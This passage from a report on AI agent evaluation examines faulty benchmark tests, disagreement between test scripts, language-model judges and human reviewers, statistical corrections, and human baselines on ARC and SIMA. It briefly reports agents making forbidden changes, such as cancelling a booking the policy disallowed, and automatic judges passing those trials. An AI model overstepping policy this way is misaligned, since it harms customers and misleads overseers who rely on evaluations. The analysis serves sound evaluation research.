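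Many faults survived this process. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 problems that its model o3 did not consistently solve. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4 percent had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the benchmark. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed", after an earlier estimate that 5 to 10 percent of problems had errors.

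These findings seem to conflict with METR's study, which assumed that the tests never reject a good patch. METR checked this assumption on the 31 failed patches, which covered 27 problems, and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one problem. The samples explain much of the difference. OpenAI examined problems that a strong model kept failing, and such problems are especially likely to have faulty tests. METR took its 31 patches from a pilot and a later check and didn't select them at random.

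One in 27 is also compatible with a true share as high as 19 percent. If maintainers would have accepted 19 percent of the patches that failed the tests, the test pass rate would still exceed the maintainers' acceptance rate, but METR's normalised gap would shrink from 24 to about 12 points.

When OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how it later also audited that benchmark. An automatic filter first flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then ran the tests and read the code for the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision on each. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4 percent of the benchmark. In a parallel review, five engineers formed an opinion of each flagged task before they saw the filter's analysis. They found 249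 broken tasks, or 34.1 percent.

The audit identified four kinds of fault:

- tests that require details the instructions never mention, even though other solutions would work;
- instructions that omit a requirement which the agent could not reasonably infer;
- tests that check too little of the requested feature, so that incomplete work passes;
- instructions that point towards the wrong behaviour.

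Tests that check too little cause false acceptances, and the other faults mostly cause false rejections. The engineers named tests that check too little as the main problem in 9.4 percent of the benchmark's tasks. The figure was 4.1 percent in the AI-assisted review. The two reviews agreed more on whether a task was broken than on what was wrong with it.

OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken, and it has withdrawn its recommendation. The true share could be higher, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag.

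The top score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. If only 70 percent of the tasks are sound, a model that scores 80.3 percent must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Weak tests explain some of these passes. In other cases, the model may have guessed an unstated requirement or learned the published solution during training. The score could therefore be higher or lower than the share of such tasks the model can really do.

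### What each kind of evaluator misses

The script, the automatic judge and the human evaluator can reach different verdicts on the same trial. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) compares their verdicts on 2,160 trials from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Agents built on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, both from 2025, handled 50 airline tasks and 40 shop tasks. Each model attempted every task 12 times, three times without safeguards and nine times with various checks before it could change the database.

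In one trial, a customer asked to cancel a booking that the airline's policy didn't allow anyone to cancel. The agent cancelled it anyway and ended the conversation politely. The benchmark's script failed the trial because the database showed the booking as cancelled, but an automatic judge that read the transcript passed it.

Im also used a much simpler rule, under which a trial passes if the agent changed the database on a task that requires a change, or left it unchanged on a task that doesn't. This change check can be run without a language model or a record of the correct final state of the database, but someone has to note for each task whether a change is expected.

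To find out which verdicts were right, Im and a colleague independently labelled 120 trials without seeing any other verdict, then discussed their disagreements. They gave separate judgments on whether the agent had handled the request correctly, followed the policy, and been right to change the database or leave it alone. The sample deliberately included different patterns of disagreement between the evaluators, so Im weighted the results to represent all 2,160 trials.

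People judged that the agents handled the request correctly in 56.8 percent of trials, after weighting. The table shows what the other evaluators would have reported, with error rates calculated from Im's figures. The last column covers 11 trials in which the task required no change but the agent made one that people agreed was wrong.

| Evaluator | Success rate | False acceptance | False rejection | Forbidden changes passed |
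|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's script | 53 percent | 16 percent | 20 percent | 0 of 11 |
| Change check | 77 percent | 50 percent | 3 percent | 0 of 11 |
| GPT-4.1-mini as judge | 95 percent | 92 percent | 3 percent | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with the policy | 95 percent | 88 percent | 0 percent | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol as judge | 57 percent | 30 percent | 23 percent | 6 of 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 15 percent | 0 percent | 74 percent | 0 of 11 |

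Different ways of judging the same trials give success rates from 15 to 95 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy gives almost exactly the human rate, but only because its mistakes cancel out, and it disagrees with people on about a quarter of the trials. A developer could use its overall rate for these agents but couldn't rely on the model to identify which conversations failed.

When the GPT-4.1-mini judge evaluated a trial twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2 percent of the time. Yet it passed 929 of the 1,007 trials that the script failed. Repeating a judgment can reveal random errors, but not a consistent bias, such as a tendency to pass trials because the conversation was polite.

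Im tested whether the judge lacked information. It normally received shortened transcripts, but it still passed 10 of the 11 forbidden changes when given the full ones. Adding the policy made little difference to GPT-4.1-mini but made GPT-5.6 Sol far too strict, so that it failed 40 of the 55 trials in which people found nothing wrong.

The change check caught all 11 forbidden changes, but this was guaranteed, because a trial counted as one only if the agent had changed the database when the task required no change, which is exactly what the check looks for. Its results are more informative for the 53 trials in which people found that the agent's decision to change the database, or not to, was wrong in some way. The check caught 24 of these, while the script caught 40. In most of the trials the check missed, a change was necessary but the agent made the wrong one or made it at the wrong time.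 For example, if a customer wants to cancel a flight to Chicago and the agent cancels one to Denver, the check passes the trial.

The script checks the final state against the correct one, so it catches many errors of this kind. But it also failed a fifth of the trials that people thought the agent had handled correctly. It can't be used unless someone has specified the correct result in advance, and usually nobody has when an agent is working with real customers.

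No evaluator was useful for judging whether the agent had followed the policy. The script, the change check and the judges agreed with people on 46 to 68 percent of trials, while a rule that called every trial compliant would have agreed on 68.8 percent. The human labels were also least reliable for this criterion. Kappa between the two annotators was only 0.31, even after they had met to clarify the criterion, compared with 0.48 for the decision about changing the database and 0.69 for handling the request. As with GDPval, such disagreement limits how well any judge can score.

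The study is limited in other ways. Im was one of the annotators, and the other worked for the same company. There were only 11 forbidden changes, and all the judges were OpenAI models. The agents were from 2025, and newer ones may make different mistakes. Without safeguards, these agents made forbidden changes in 19.3 percent of airline trials and 0.8 percent of shop trials.

An evaluator can easily miss evidence, as one of the safeguards did. This safeguard was a language model that checked each change before the agent could make it. It rejected a legitimate change to a shop order five times, mostly because it could not confirm that the order was still pending. The shop's system had supplied the order's status at character 950 of a message, but the software passed on only the first 800 characters. The agent never made the change, so the script marked the trial as a failure, while the automatic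 judge read a polite conversation and marked it as a success.

A company that has no correct final states to compare against could run both the change check and an automatic judge, and have people review the trials on which the two disagree. In Im's data, that would be about 22 percent of trials. In another 23 percent, the judge and the change check both passed the trial but the script failed it, often because the agent had changed the wrong thing. People would find such errors only by also reviewing a random sample of the trials that both had passed.

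## Whether an automatic judge can stand in for people

A developer who releases a new version of an agent every few weeks would rather have a language model give the verdicts than pay people to read hundreds of transcripts each time. The usual argument for doing so runs as follows:

1. Human verdicts are the reference for whether an agent succeeded.
2. An automatic judge gives the same verdict as people on about 85 percent of trials.
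3. The success rate from the judge can therefore replace the one from people.

An automatic judge that usually agrees with people can still give the wrong success rate, because the error depends on which way their verdicts differ as well as how often. With 85 percent agreement, the judge's success rate is exactly right if its mistakes cancel out, and 15 points too high or too low if they all go the same way.

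### WebJudge in 2025

WebJudge is the automatic judge that Xue and colleagues built for web agents. It makes a good test of the argument because people had labelled every trial it judged. It works in three steps:

1. A language model reads the task and lists its key points, which are the requirements the agent must meet. For a restaurant search, these might be the location and the minimum rating.
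2. The model describes each screenshot and rates its relevance to the task from 1 to 5. WebJudge keeps only the screenshots that reach a set score.
3. The model receives the task, the key points, the remaining screenshots and the list of the agent's actions, and decides whether the trial succeeded.

Older judges either used only the last screenshot and missed earlier evidence, or used every screenshot, which overloads the model when there are more than a hundred. WebJudge also does not use the agent's final answer, unlike WebVoyager's judge.

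With the model o4-mini, WebJudge's verdicts matched people's on 85.7 percent of trials, averaged over six agents. Two older methods using the same model matched on 79.5 and 78.7 percent. The agents' success rates as measured by WebJudge differed from those based on human verdicts by an average of 3.8 percentage points.

However, WebJudge gave Claude Computer Use 3.7 a success rate of 47.3 percent, 9 points below the 56.3 percent that people gave it. Operator therefore led Claude by 11 points according to WebJudge but by only 5 according to people. Averaging over more agents wouldn't remove such errors, because the o4-mini version of WebJudge underestimated the success rates of all six agents, and the GPT-4o version overestimated all six.

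The published figures are enough to work out the judge's two error rates for each agent. In Claude's 300 trials, people passed 169 and WebJudge passed 142, a difference of 27, and the two disagreed on 53. WebJudge must therefore have wrongly failed 40 trials and wrongly passed 13. The table gives the results for all six agents.

| Agent | Success rate by people | Success rate by WebJudge | Agreement | Kappa | False acceptance | False rejection |
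|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct | 30.7% | 30.0% | 85.3% | 0.65 | 10% | 25% |
| Agent-E | 28.0% | 27.0% | 86.3% | 0.66 | 9% | 26% |
| Browser Use | 30.0% | 26.0% | 89.3% | 0.74 | 5% | 24% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29.0% | 24.0% | 87.0% | 0.67 | 6% | 31% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3% | 47.3% | 82.3% | 0.65 | 10% | 24% |
| Operator | 61.3% | 58.3% | 83.7% | 0.66 | 17% | 16% |

WebJudge made almost the same kinds of mistakes on SeeAct and Claude Computer Use 3.7, and its agreement with human judges (kappa) was 0.65 for both. But the success rate it estimated was less than 1 point off for SeeAct and 9 points off for Claude. Claude succeeded more often, so WebJudge had more successes to wrongly reject and fewer failures to wrongly pass.

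The gap also grew on other tasks. Xue and colleagues ran WebJudge on transcripts that experts had labeled for Lù and colleagues. The o4-mini version had done better than the GPT-4o version on the original tasks, but here its success rates differed from the experts' by 10.5 points on average, compared with 5.9 points for the GPT-4o version. For an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the WebArena success rate was 33.3 percent according to the o4-mini version and 55.1 percent according to the experts.

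### Where the comparison with human agreement comes from

An automatic judge that agrees with people 85 percent of the time sounds good enough partly because people often disagree with one another just as much. This comparison comes from a 2023 chatbot study, MT-Bench, in which Zheng and colleagues had people and GPT-4 choose the better of two chatbot answers. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with people 85 percent of the time, while people agreed with one another 81 percent. Wang and colleagues credit this study with popularising language models as judges.

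A chatbot study of this kind measures people's preferences, so a judge only has to predict a person's preference as well as another person would. Matching people's verdicts is not enough when the judge must decide whether an agent booked a flight, because two people can agree about that and both be wrong. The evidence is also harder to find, since the proof that a booking failed may be in one screenshot out of a hundred, whereas a chatbot's answer is all on the page.

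A verdict of success or failure also requires a pass mark, which choosing the better of two answers does not. A judge whose pass mark is too strict lowers every agent's success rate. If two people disagree on 19 percent of trials, but each is too strict about as often as too lenient, their success rates could both be right. A judge that disagrees with them on only 15 percent of trials, but is too strict every time, would give a rate 15 points too low.

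### How the error depends on the success rate

In the earlier example of 300 trials, the agent's true success rate was 30 percent and its judged rate was 33 percent. The judge's false acceptance rate was 11.4 percent, and its false rejection rate was 16.7 percent.

Suppose the same judge reviews 300 trials of a stronger agent that truly succeeds 60 percent of the time. If its error rates stay the same, the judge passes 150 of the 180 successes and about 14 of the 120 failures. The judged success rate is 54.6 percent, and the judge agrees with people on 85.4 percent of trials. The judge reduces the stronger agent's lead from 30 points to 21.6 because it overstates the weaker agent's success rate and understates the stronger one's.

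In general,

judged rate = true rate × (1 − false rejection) + (1 − true rate) × false acceptance

which is the same as

judged rate = false acceptance + true rate × (1 − false rejection − false acceptance)

The last bracket is 0.719 in this example, so a real difference of 10 points between two agents appears as about 7. The judge overstates true success rates below about 41 percent and understates those above it. With WebJudge's error rates on SeeAct, this crossover would be at about 29 percent, which is close to SeeAct's own rate and far below Claude's.

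Solving the equation for the true rate gives a correction:

true rate = (judged rate − false acceptance) / (1 − false rejection − false acceptance)

For the stronger agent, this gives (0.546 − 0.114) / 0.719, or 60 percent, which is the correct rate. Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen correction, after a 1978 method for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

A judge's error rates on one agent don't always give a good correction for another. Correcting WebJudge's results with its error rates on SeeAct works well for Claude Computer Use 3.7, raising the success rate from 47.3 percent to 57.4 percent, about 1 point from the human figure. But the same correction raises Operator's rate from 58.3 percent to 74.3 percent, when people found 61.3 percent. It overshoots because WebJudge accepted a larger share of Operator's failures than of SeeAct's and rejected a smaller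 share of Operator's successes.

### When the judge's error rates change

Suppose the judge in the invented example accepts 25 percent of the stronger agent's failures instead of 11.4 percent, perhaps because they look more convincing. It then passes 150 successes and 30 failures, or 60 percent of the 300 trials, which happens to be the true rate. A developer who applies the old correction gets (0.60 − 0.114) / 0.719, or 67.6 percent. That puts the stronger agent 37.6 points ahead of the weaker one instead of 30.

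The additional false acceptances raised the judged rate by 5.4 points, and dividing by 0.719 increased the error to 7.6 points. You can't detect the problem from the judged rate alone, because a judge with unchanged error rates would also produce a judged rate of 60 percent for an agent that truly succeeded 67.6 percent of the time.

In the September preprint *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) tested how often this happens with coding agents. The main data came from 35 versions of one simple agent, most of them running on different models, and 250 problems from SWE-bench Verified. Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini and GPT-6 Sol judged each patch from only the problem description and the code. Li compared their judgments with whether the patch had passed the benchmark's tests.

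The judges' false acceptance rates varied widely between agents. GPT-6 Sol, the strictest judge, accepted 2 to 69 percent of failed patches, depending on the agent, and Gemini accepted 7.5 to 95 percent. The better an agent did on the tests, the larger the share of its failed patches the judges accepted, even compared with other agents' failures on the same problems. The rank correlation between agents' test performance and false acceptance rates averaged 0.82, where 1 means the two rankings are identical. In a later check on eight versions of another coding agent, OpenHands, it was 0.94.

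Li then compared 20 pairs of older and newer versions. The judges misjudged the change in success rate by 3.8 percentage points on average. When Li corrected the new version's score using error rates from the old version, the average error rose to 19.5 points. The correction increased the error in 59 of 60 combinations of judge and pair.

The correction increased the error partly because it divides by 1 − false rejection − false acceptance. For these judges, that number was typically between 0.19 and 0.38, so dividing by it multiplied any error by roughly three to five. But in simulations where the judges' error rates did not depend on the agent, the correction increased the average error only 1.7 times, compared with about five times in the real data. Much of the added error therefore came from real changes in how the judges treated different versions.

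After one upgrade to an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, its success rate fell by 0.4 points when measured by tests, but rose by 8 points when judged by GPT-5 mini and by 9.6 points when judged by GPT-6 Sol. Both gains were statistically significant, so a developer who relied on either judge would have announced an improvement that the tests did not support.

These results depend on the tests, which sometimes reject correct patches. Li used another model, GPT-5.5, to review a sample of patches that had failed the tests but been accepted by at least two judges. GPT-5.5 disagreed with the test result for 23 percent of them. The rate was about the same for strong and weak agents, so faulty tests probably don't explain the trend. However, GPT-5.5 may make the same mistakes as the judges, and no person has yet reviewed the patches.

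Li also analysed web transcripts from Lù and colleagues. This evidence is weaker, but human experts labelled the transcripts. All 15 automatic evaluators accepted failures by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest of the four agents, more often than other agents' failures on the same tasks, by 5 points on average. All 15 accepted failures by Llama 3.3, the weakest agent, less often. With only four agents, this pattern could be due to chance. Correcting one agent's score with error rates measured on another raised the average error from 4.3 to 6.7 points, a much smaller increase than for the coding agents.

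It is not clear why judges accept more of the failures of strong agents. One possible reason is that strong agents describe their work more persuasively. Li tested this by also showing judges the agent's closing message, and found no measurable increase in false acceptance.

The cause is easier to see on τ-bench's shop tasks, where GPT-4o's success rate was 9 points lower than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's according to the database check but 17.8 points higher according to GPT-6 Sol. The shop's policy forbids an agent to use a tool and reply to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule about seven times per conversation that passed the database check, while GPT-4o rarely broke it. When GPT-6 Sol rejected one of Claude's conversations that had passed the check, it cited the rule nearly a third of the time.

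The database check doesn't cover this rule, but Li asked the judges whether the agent had followed the policy. GPT-6 Sol may have been right by that standard. A better model wouldn't remove the disagreement. The shop would have to decide whether breaking the rule counts as failure, then give the same criterion to its judge and the people who check it.

### The best judges of 2026

Several newer judges agree with people more often than WebJudge did. Wang and colleagues reached 90.9 percent agreement on phone tasks with a simple judge that gives Gemini 3 Flash the list of actions and up to 48 evenly spaced screenshots. *iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on simulated iPhones and used GPT-5.4 Mini as the judge. Rosset and colleagues compared their rubric-based judge, the Universal Verifier, with WebJudge on the same web trials. The Universal Verifier runs on GPT-5.2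 and selects the most relevant screenshots separately for each rubric item.

| Judge | Trials | Agreement with people | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple judge on Gemini 3 Flash | 931 phone trials | 90.9% | about 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 128 iPhone trials | 89% | 0.77 |
| Universal Verifier | 106 web trials | 88% | 0.58 |
| WebJudge on o4-mini | the same 106 trials | 64% | 0.26 |
| Universal Verifier | 140 other web trials | 81% | 0.64 |
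| WebJudge on o4-mini | the same 140 trials | 72% | 0.44 |

The kappa for the phone trials is an estimate, which assumes that the judge passed about half of them, as people did.

GPT-5.4 Mini and the Universal Verifier have almost the same agreement rate in the table's second and third rows, but very different kappas. The error rates Rosset and colleagues report imply that the agent succeeded in only about 17 percent of the 106 web trials. A judge that marked every trial a failure would have agreed with people about 83 percent of the time, not far below the Universal Verifier's 88 percent.

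WebJudge did much worse than that, accepting 40 percent of the failures. Its verdicts would have given a success rate of about 48 percent for an agent that succeeded 17 percent of the time. The tasks came from the benchmark on which WebJudge had reached 85.7 percent agreement a year earlier, but the annotators were different, and so was the agent, Microsoft's Fara-7B. WebJudge also doesn't read the final answer, so it can miss a failure that only the answer reveals. In one trial, the agent opened the right page of neighbourhood maps but never gave the user the list.

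Using a stronger model, GPT-5.2, raised WebJudge's agreement on the 106 trials to 74 percent and its kappa to 0.31, still well below the Universal Verifier's kappa of 0.58 with the same model.

The Universal Verifier also caught human mistakes. After judging each trial on their own, the annotators saw the verifier's verdict and reasoning, and they changed 16.6 percent of their outcome verdicts, nearly always from success to failure. In one task, the agent had to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. It set the right filters, and an annotator was inclined to trust the result until the verifier identified a cheaper car in the same list.

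Some of these changes were surely corrections, but annotators may also have deferred to a detailed explanation. The claim that the verifier agrees with people as well as people agree with one another depends heavily on whether the labels date from before or after annotators saw its verdicts. Before they saw them, kappa was 0.57 between annotators and 0.39 between the verifier and people. Afterwards, kappa between the verifier and people was 0.63. The 0.39 figure is the fairer one to compare with 0.57, because it comes from people who judged independently.

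Jang and colleagues checked their judge only on trials by Claude Opus 4.6, then used it to score six models in two set-ups each. Success rates ranged from 10.5 to 51.9 percent. The researchers report that checks with other judges did not change their conclusions, but those checks would not reveal errors that all the judges share. If the judge wrongly accepted 9 percent of failures, an agent that never succeeded would score 9 percent, close to the lowest reported rate of 10.5 percent. Li's findings suggest that judges accept fewer failures from weak agents, so the real error may be smaller. Having people review a few dozen of the weakest agent's passes would help to show how large it is.

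The phone study by Wang and colleagues offers the best support for replacing people with an automatic judge, because it covers four agents and six sets of tasks. The best judge ranked the 24 combinations by success rate almost as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.97. Other judges' rankings differed from people's by as many as 13 places.

The result applies only to the judge tested. Changing the underlying model shifted a single judging method's agreement by 5.6 to 10.5 points. The direction of the errors also changed. Among trials that at least four of five methods got wrong, judges on GPT-5-mini mostly marked successes as failures, while judges on a Qwen model marked failures as successes in 71 of 78 cases. A developer who switches to a newer or cheaper model therefore needs to check the judge again.

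### Checking a sample of each agent's trials

Developers often keep a fixed set of labelled trials and rerun the judge on it from time to time. This shows whether the judge has changed, but people have to label some of a new agent's trials to find out whether the judge makes different mistakes on that agent's work.

They don't have to label all of them. Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method from 2023, combines the judge's verdicts on every trial with human verdicts on a random sample:

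estimated rate = judged rate on all trials + (human rate − judged rate) on the sample

In the earlier example, the judge passed 60 percent of the stronger agent's 300 trials. People label 100 of those trials, chosen at random, and pass 57. The judge passed 58 of the same 100, so the estimate is 60 + (57 − 58), or 59 percent. This is higher than the 57 percent from the human labels alone because the judge passed 60 percent of the full set but only 58 percent of the sample, which suggests that the sample had a slightly lower success rate.

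The method doesn't need the judge's error rates from an earlier agent. If the judge becomes more lenient, the difference between its verdicts and people's on the sample will reflect the change, and the formula subtracts that difference. The sample has to be random. If people check only the trials that look suspicious, the judge's error on those trials won't represent its error on the rest. Any mistakes the human evaluators make will also affect the estimate.

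The judge saves more labour the more closely its verdicts match people's. In the example, 100 human labels alone give a standard error of 4.9 points. Adding the judge's verdicts reduces it to 4.6 points, or to 4.3 with a refined version of the method that gives the judge less weight the worse it predicts human verdicts. Reaching 4.3 points with labels alone would take about 129 trials, so the judge saves about 29 labels. An evaluation took 11.4 minutes in the Remote Labor Index. At that rate, the 100 labels would take 19 hours of work with one evaluator per trial.

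The savings can be smaller when a developer compares two versions of an agent. The versions mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks, so the judge has to be right about the few where they differ. Li simulated such comparisons with reference verdicts for both versions on 80 tasks. The table shows the average width of the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference in success rates.

| Method | Coding agents | Web agents |
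|---|---|---|
| Reference verdicts alone | 14.9 points | 15.8 points |
| With the judge, basic version | 19.8 points | 17.6 points |
| With the judge, weighted version | 14.2 points | 13.8 points |

The basic version made the intervals wider, because the judges' mistakes added more noise than their verdicts removed. The weighted version narrowed them by 5 percent for coding agents and 13 percent for web agents. Its intervals contained the true difference about 94 percent of the time, close to the intended 95 percent. Intervals based on the judge alone contained it only 80 percent of the time for coding agents and 77 percent for web agents. With only 20 labelled tasks, the weighted version's intervals contained it about 90 percent of the time, and Li suggests a rough minimum of 40 labelled tasks.

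Detecting a small improvement takes far more labels. Li considers two versions that get different results on a quarter of the tasks and whose success rates differ by 5 percentage points. For an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference on a fixed set of 300 tasks, people would have to label both versions on about 217 tasks without a judge, or 202 with a judge as informative as the typical one for the web agents. To find out which version will do better on future tasks of the same kind, they would have to label about 778 tasks without a judge, or 613 with one.

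## Human performance as the yardstick

Whether a 70 percent success rate is impressive depends on how often people complete the same tasks. Evaluators therefore often have people do the agent's tasks and report their success rate as a human baseline. That baseline depends on which people take part and how the evaluator combines their results.

### The average, the expert, the best and the panel

Whether an agent has reached "human level" depends on which human score the evaluator compares it with. Suppose four people attempt the same ten puzzles and solve four, five, six and nine of them. Their average is 60 percent, and the best of them scores 90 percent. If one of the other three solved the puzzle that the best person missed, the four score 100 percent as a panel. An expert from outside the group, such as a professional puzzle designer, might solve eight. An agent that solves seven beats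 the average person but not the expert, the best of the four or the panel.

The right human baseline depends on the decision. A company that would otherwise give the work to an ordinary employee should compare the agent with ordinary employees, and a client who would otherwise hire a specialist should compare it with specialists. A panel helps a benchmark's designer show that no task is impossible, but its score is a poor measure of how well any one person does, and it rises with the panel's size. If each person independently has a 50 percent chance of solving a task, there is a 99.9 percent chance that at least one of ten people will solve it.

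### Human results on the ARC puzzles

ARC-AGI is a series of abstract puzzles meant to be manageable for people without special training but hard for AI. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid.

*H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) tested 1,729 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers on the first version. Most workers received five tasks, drawn at random from either the 400 training tasks or the 400 public evaluation tasks, so ten to twelve people attempted each task on average. Workers had three attempts at each task and learned after each attempt whether it was right. On average, they solved 76.2 percent of the training tasks and 64.2 percent of the evaluation tasks.

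For the second version, *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports tests with 407 people in 90-minute sessions. The designers kept a task only if at least two people solved at least part of it within two attempts. The average test-taker solved 66 percent of the tasks they attempted. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the puzzles, gives an average of 60 percent on its website but doesn't make clear which tasks that covers. Both figures are well below the 85 percent required for the grand prize in ARC Prize's 2025 competition.

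The third version replaces the grids with 135 small interactive games, called environments, that come without instructions. Players must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. ARC Prize Foundation's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a study of 458 members of the public, who had one attempt at each environment they saw. At least two people completed each environment. The foundation lists 342 plays of the 25 environments it has made public, and players completed the environment in 145 of them (42 percent). All ten players completed the easiest of these environments, and two of 14 completed the hardest.

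| Tasks | What the figure measures | Human result |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, public evaluation set | Average crowd worker, first attempt | 47.8 percent |
| ARC-AGI-1, public evaluation set | Average crowd worker, up to three attempts | 64.2 percent |
| ARC-AGI-1, public evaluation set | Tasks that at least one worker solved | 98.8 percent |
| ARC-AGI-1, private tasks | Two individual testers | 97 and 98 percent |
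| ARC-AGI-2 | Average test-taker | 66 percent |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Tasks that at least two people solved | 100 percent |
| ARC-AGI-3, 25 public environments | Plays that ended in completion | 42 percent |
| ARC-AGI-3, all environments | Environments that at least two people completed | 100 percent |

In late 2024, a preview of OpenAI's model o3 scored 76 percent on a partly private set of ARC-AGI-1 tasks, and 88 percent with about a hundred times the spending per task. The *ARC-AGI-2* paper describes this as the first time an AI surpassed the nominal human baseline. The model beat the average crowd worker, but even its higher score was about 10 points below those of the two individual testers. These comparisons are rough because the task sets differ. Newer models score higher.

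### Why the human figures vary

Human scores depend on how many attempts are allowed. Crowd workers solved 47.8 percent of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks on the first attempt, 60.2 percent within two and 64.2 percent within three. An AI system that submits two guesses should therefore be compared with the two-attempt score of 60.2 percent. Even that comparison favours people if the system doesn't learn whether its first guess was wrong before it makes the second.

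Recruitment can matter just as much. The two individual testers scored more than 30 points above the average crowd worker, although the private tasks they attempted were generally harder than the public evaluation tasks. Some crowd workers may have been just as good. About a third solved every evaluation task they tried, but this is weak evidence of exceptional ability because each tried only five. A person with a 64 percent chance of solving each task would solve all five about 11 percent of the time.

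In the ARC-AGI-2 sessions, participants' occupation, programming skill and experience with puzzles had no clear relationship with their results. A sample of engineers might therefore do no better than the general public on puzzles like these. The same wouldn't be true of specialists preparing a tax return or a legal memo, which require specialist knowledge.

Pay and time limits affect how hard people try. LeGris and colleagues paid $10 for a set of tasks that took about half an hour, with a possible bonus of $1, and set no time limit for individual tasks. Their workers had little financial reason to persist with a difficult puzzle, and 242 of the 946 who started the evaluation tasks left early. The average score would have been 55.9 percent if those workers had failed all their remaining tasks and 68.9 percent if they had solved them all. The researchers consider both extremes unrealistic,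 but assumptions about dropouts could change the average by up to 13 points.

ARC-AGI-2's test-takers received $115 to $150 for a session and another $5 for each task they solved. The payment per task gave them more reason to try, but it also rewarded them for leaving a hard puzzle for an easier one. Any puzzle viewed for more than five seconds counted as an attempt, so skipping it would lower the average. ARC-AGI-3's participants received about $130 per session and $5 for each environment they completed.

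LeGris and colleagues therefore distinguish performance from competence. Their average measures how crowd workers typically perform at that rate of pay. Competence is whether people can solve the task at all, and the 98.8 percent figure is better evidence of that. That figure probably still underestimates competence, since only about ten people tried each task and nobody had more than three attempts.

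Measured human accuracy also depends on the choice of tasks. An earlier study put it at 83.8 percent on 40 ARC-AGI-1 training tasks, and LeGris and colleagues found 76.2 percent on all 400 training tasks. While ARC-AGI-2's designers were still choosing tasks, people solved 62 percent of the test grids they attempted. On average, 75 percent of the people who attempted a grid kept in the final benchmark solved it.

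Part of that rise is legitimate, because the designers removed tasks that may have been impossible or unclear. But they used the same people's results to choose the tasks and to calculate the baseline, which makes the final tasks look easier than they are. Suppose only one person in ten can solve a task. In a group of ten, at least two people will solve it about 26 percent of the time. When that happens, the task passes the selection rule with a measured solve rate at least double the true one. Testing a new group of people on the final tasks would give an unbiased figure.

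The result that "at least two people solved every task" reflects how the tasks were selected. ARC-AGI-2 included only tasks that at least two people had solved, and in the ARC-AGI-3 study the designers removed or revised environments that proved too difficult. The result is evidence that the tasks are possible, but it doesn't measure human ability, because a typical person could still fail half of them.

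The choice of human baseline also affects an AI's score on ARC-AGI-3, which depends on how many actions the AI needs compared with people. The ARC Prize Foundation at first compared AIs with the second-best player on each level. It switched to the median player after finding that luck played too large a part, since an early choice in one game could rule out the shortest solution. Together with another change to the scoring, this raised scores by only about half a point.

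An AI that scores 100 percent under this rule has completed every level about as efficiently as the median player. This median presumably covers only the people who finished the level, since the others have no action count for it. An AI with that score would have done much better than the typical participant, because people completed fewer than half of their plays of the public environments.

### Experienced players who succeeded 60 percent of the time

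People can also score low because of how evaluators judge them. In *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds*, Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues (2024) tested SIMA, a Google DeepMind agent that follows written instructions in video games. They compared it with people on tasks from the space exploration game No Man's Sky, ranging from "walk forward" to using a scanner to identify new animals.

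The human players had experience with the game and had helped produce the agent's training data. Judges who had played the game for at least 16 hours watched videos of the trials, usually five judges per video. They scored people and agents by the same procedure, and nobody told them that some of the videos showed people. The players succeeded 60 percent of the time and SIMA 34 percent. A version of the agent that received no instructions succeeded 11 percent of the time, so an agent could complete some tasks by chance or habit.

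Experienced players failed 40 percent of the tasks. The tasks may have been hard, the judges strict or the instructions ambiguous. Difficulty alone seems unlikely to explain the result, because the tasks included walking forward, though some others required detailed knowledge of the game.

Strict judging was part of the reason. The researchers told the judges to fail a trial if the player did anything irrelevant first, even if the player then completed the task. One person who had to recharge a mining beam opened the spaceship's menu first. Another, told to mine oxygen, switched on an analysis tool that the task didn't need. A user who wanted oxygen probably wouldn't consider the second attempt a failure.

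Ambiguous tasks probably contributed to the human failures too. Abi Raad and colleagues say that a 100 percent success rate may be unattainable because judges disagree about the less clear tasks. But they don't report how often the judges disagreed or how many human failures came from each cause.

They could find out by having the judges review the failed human trials and ignore irrelevant first actions. Trials that now pass had failed because of the strict rule. If the judges are split on a trial, the instruction was probably ambiguous, and if they all agree that the player never completed the task, the task was probably too hard. If half of the human failures were due to the strict rule, the human success rate would rise from 60 to 80 percent. The agent's failures would need the same review, because the rule may have lowered its success rate too.

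Until then, the 60 percent is useful mainly for comparing people and agents under the same rule. SIMA's 34 percent is about 57 percent of the human rate, and this ratio describes the agent more fairly than a comparison with a perfect score, which experienced players fell far short of. But like METR's division by its golden baseline, the ratio can mislead if people and agents fail for different reasons, for example if people fail because they open menus out of habit.

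### An 85 percent that is not a success rate

Researchers also use human consistency as a yardstick when they build agents to imitate people. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. They gave each transcript to a language model and had it answer survey questions as that person would. The participants answered the same questions themselves twice, two weeks apart.

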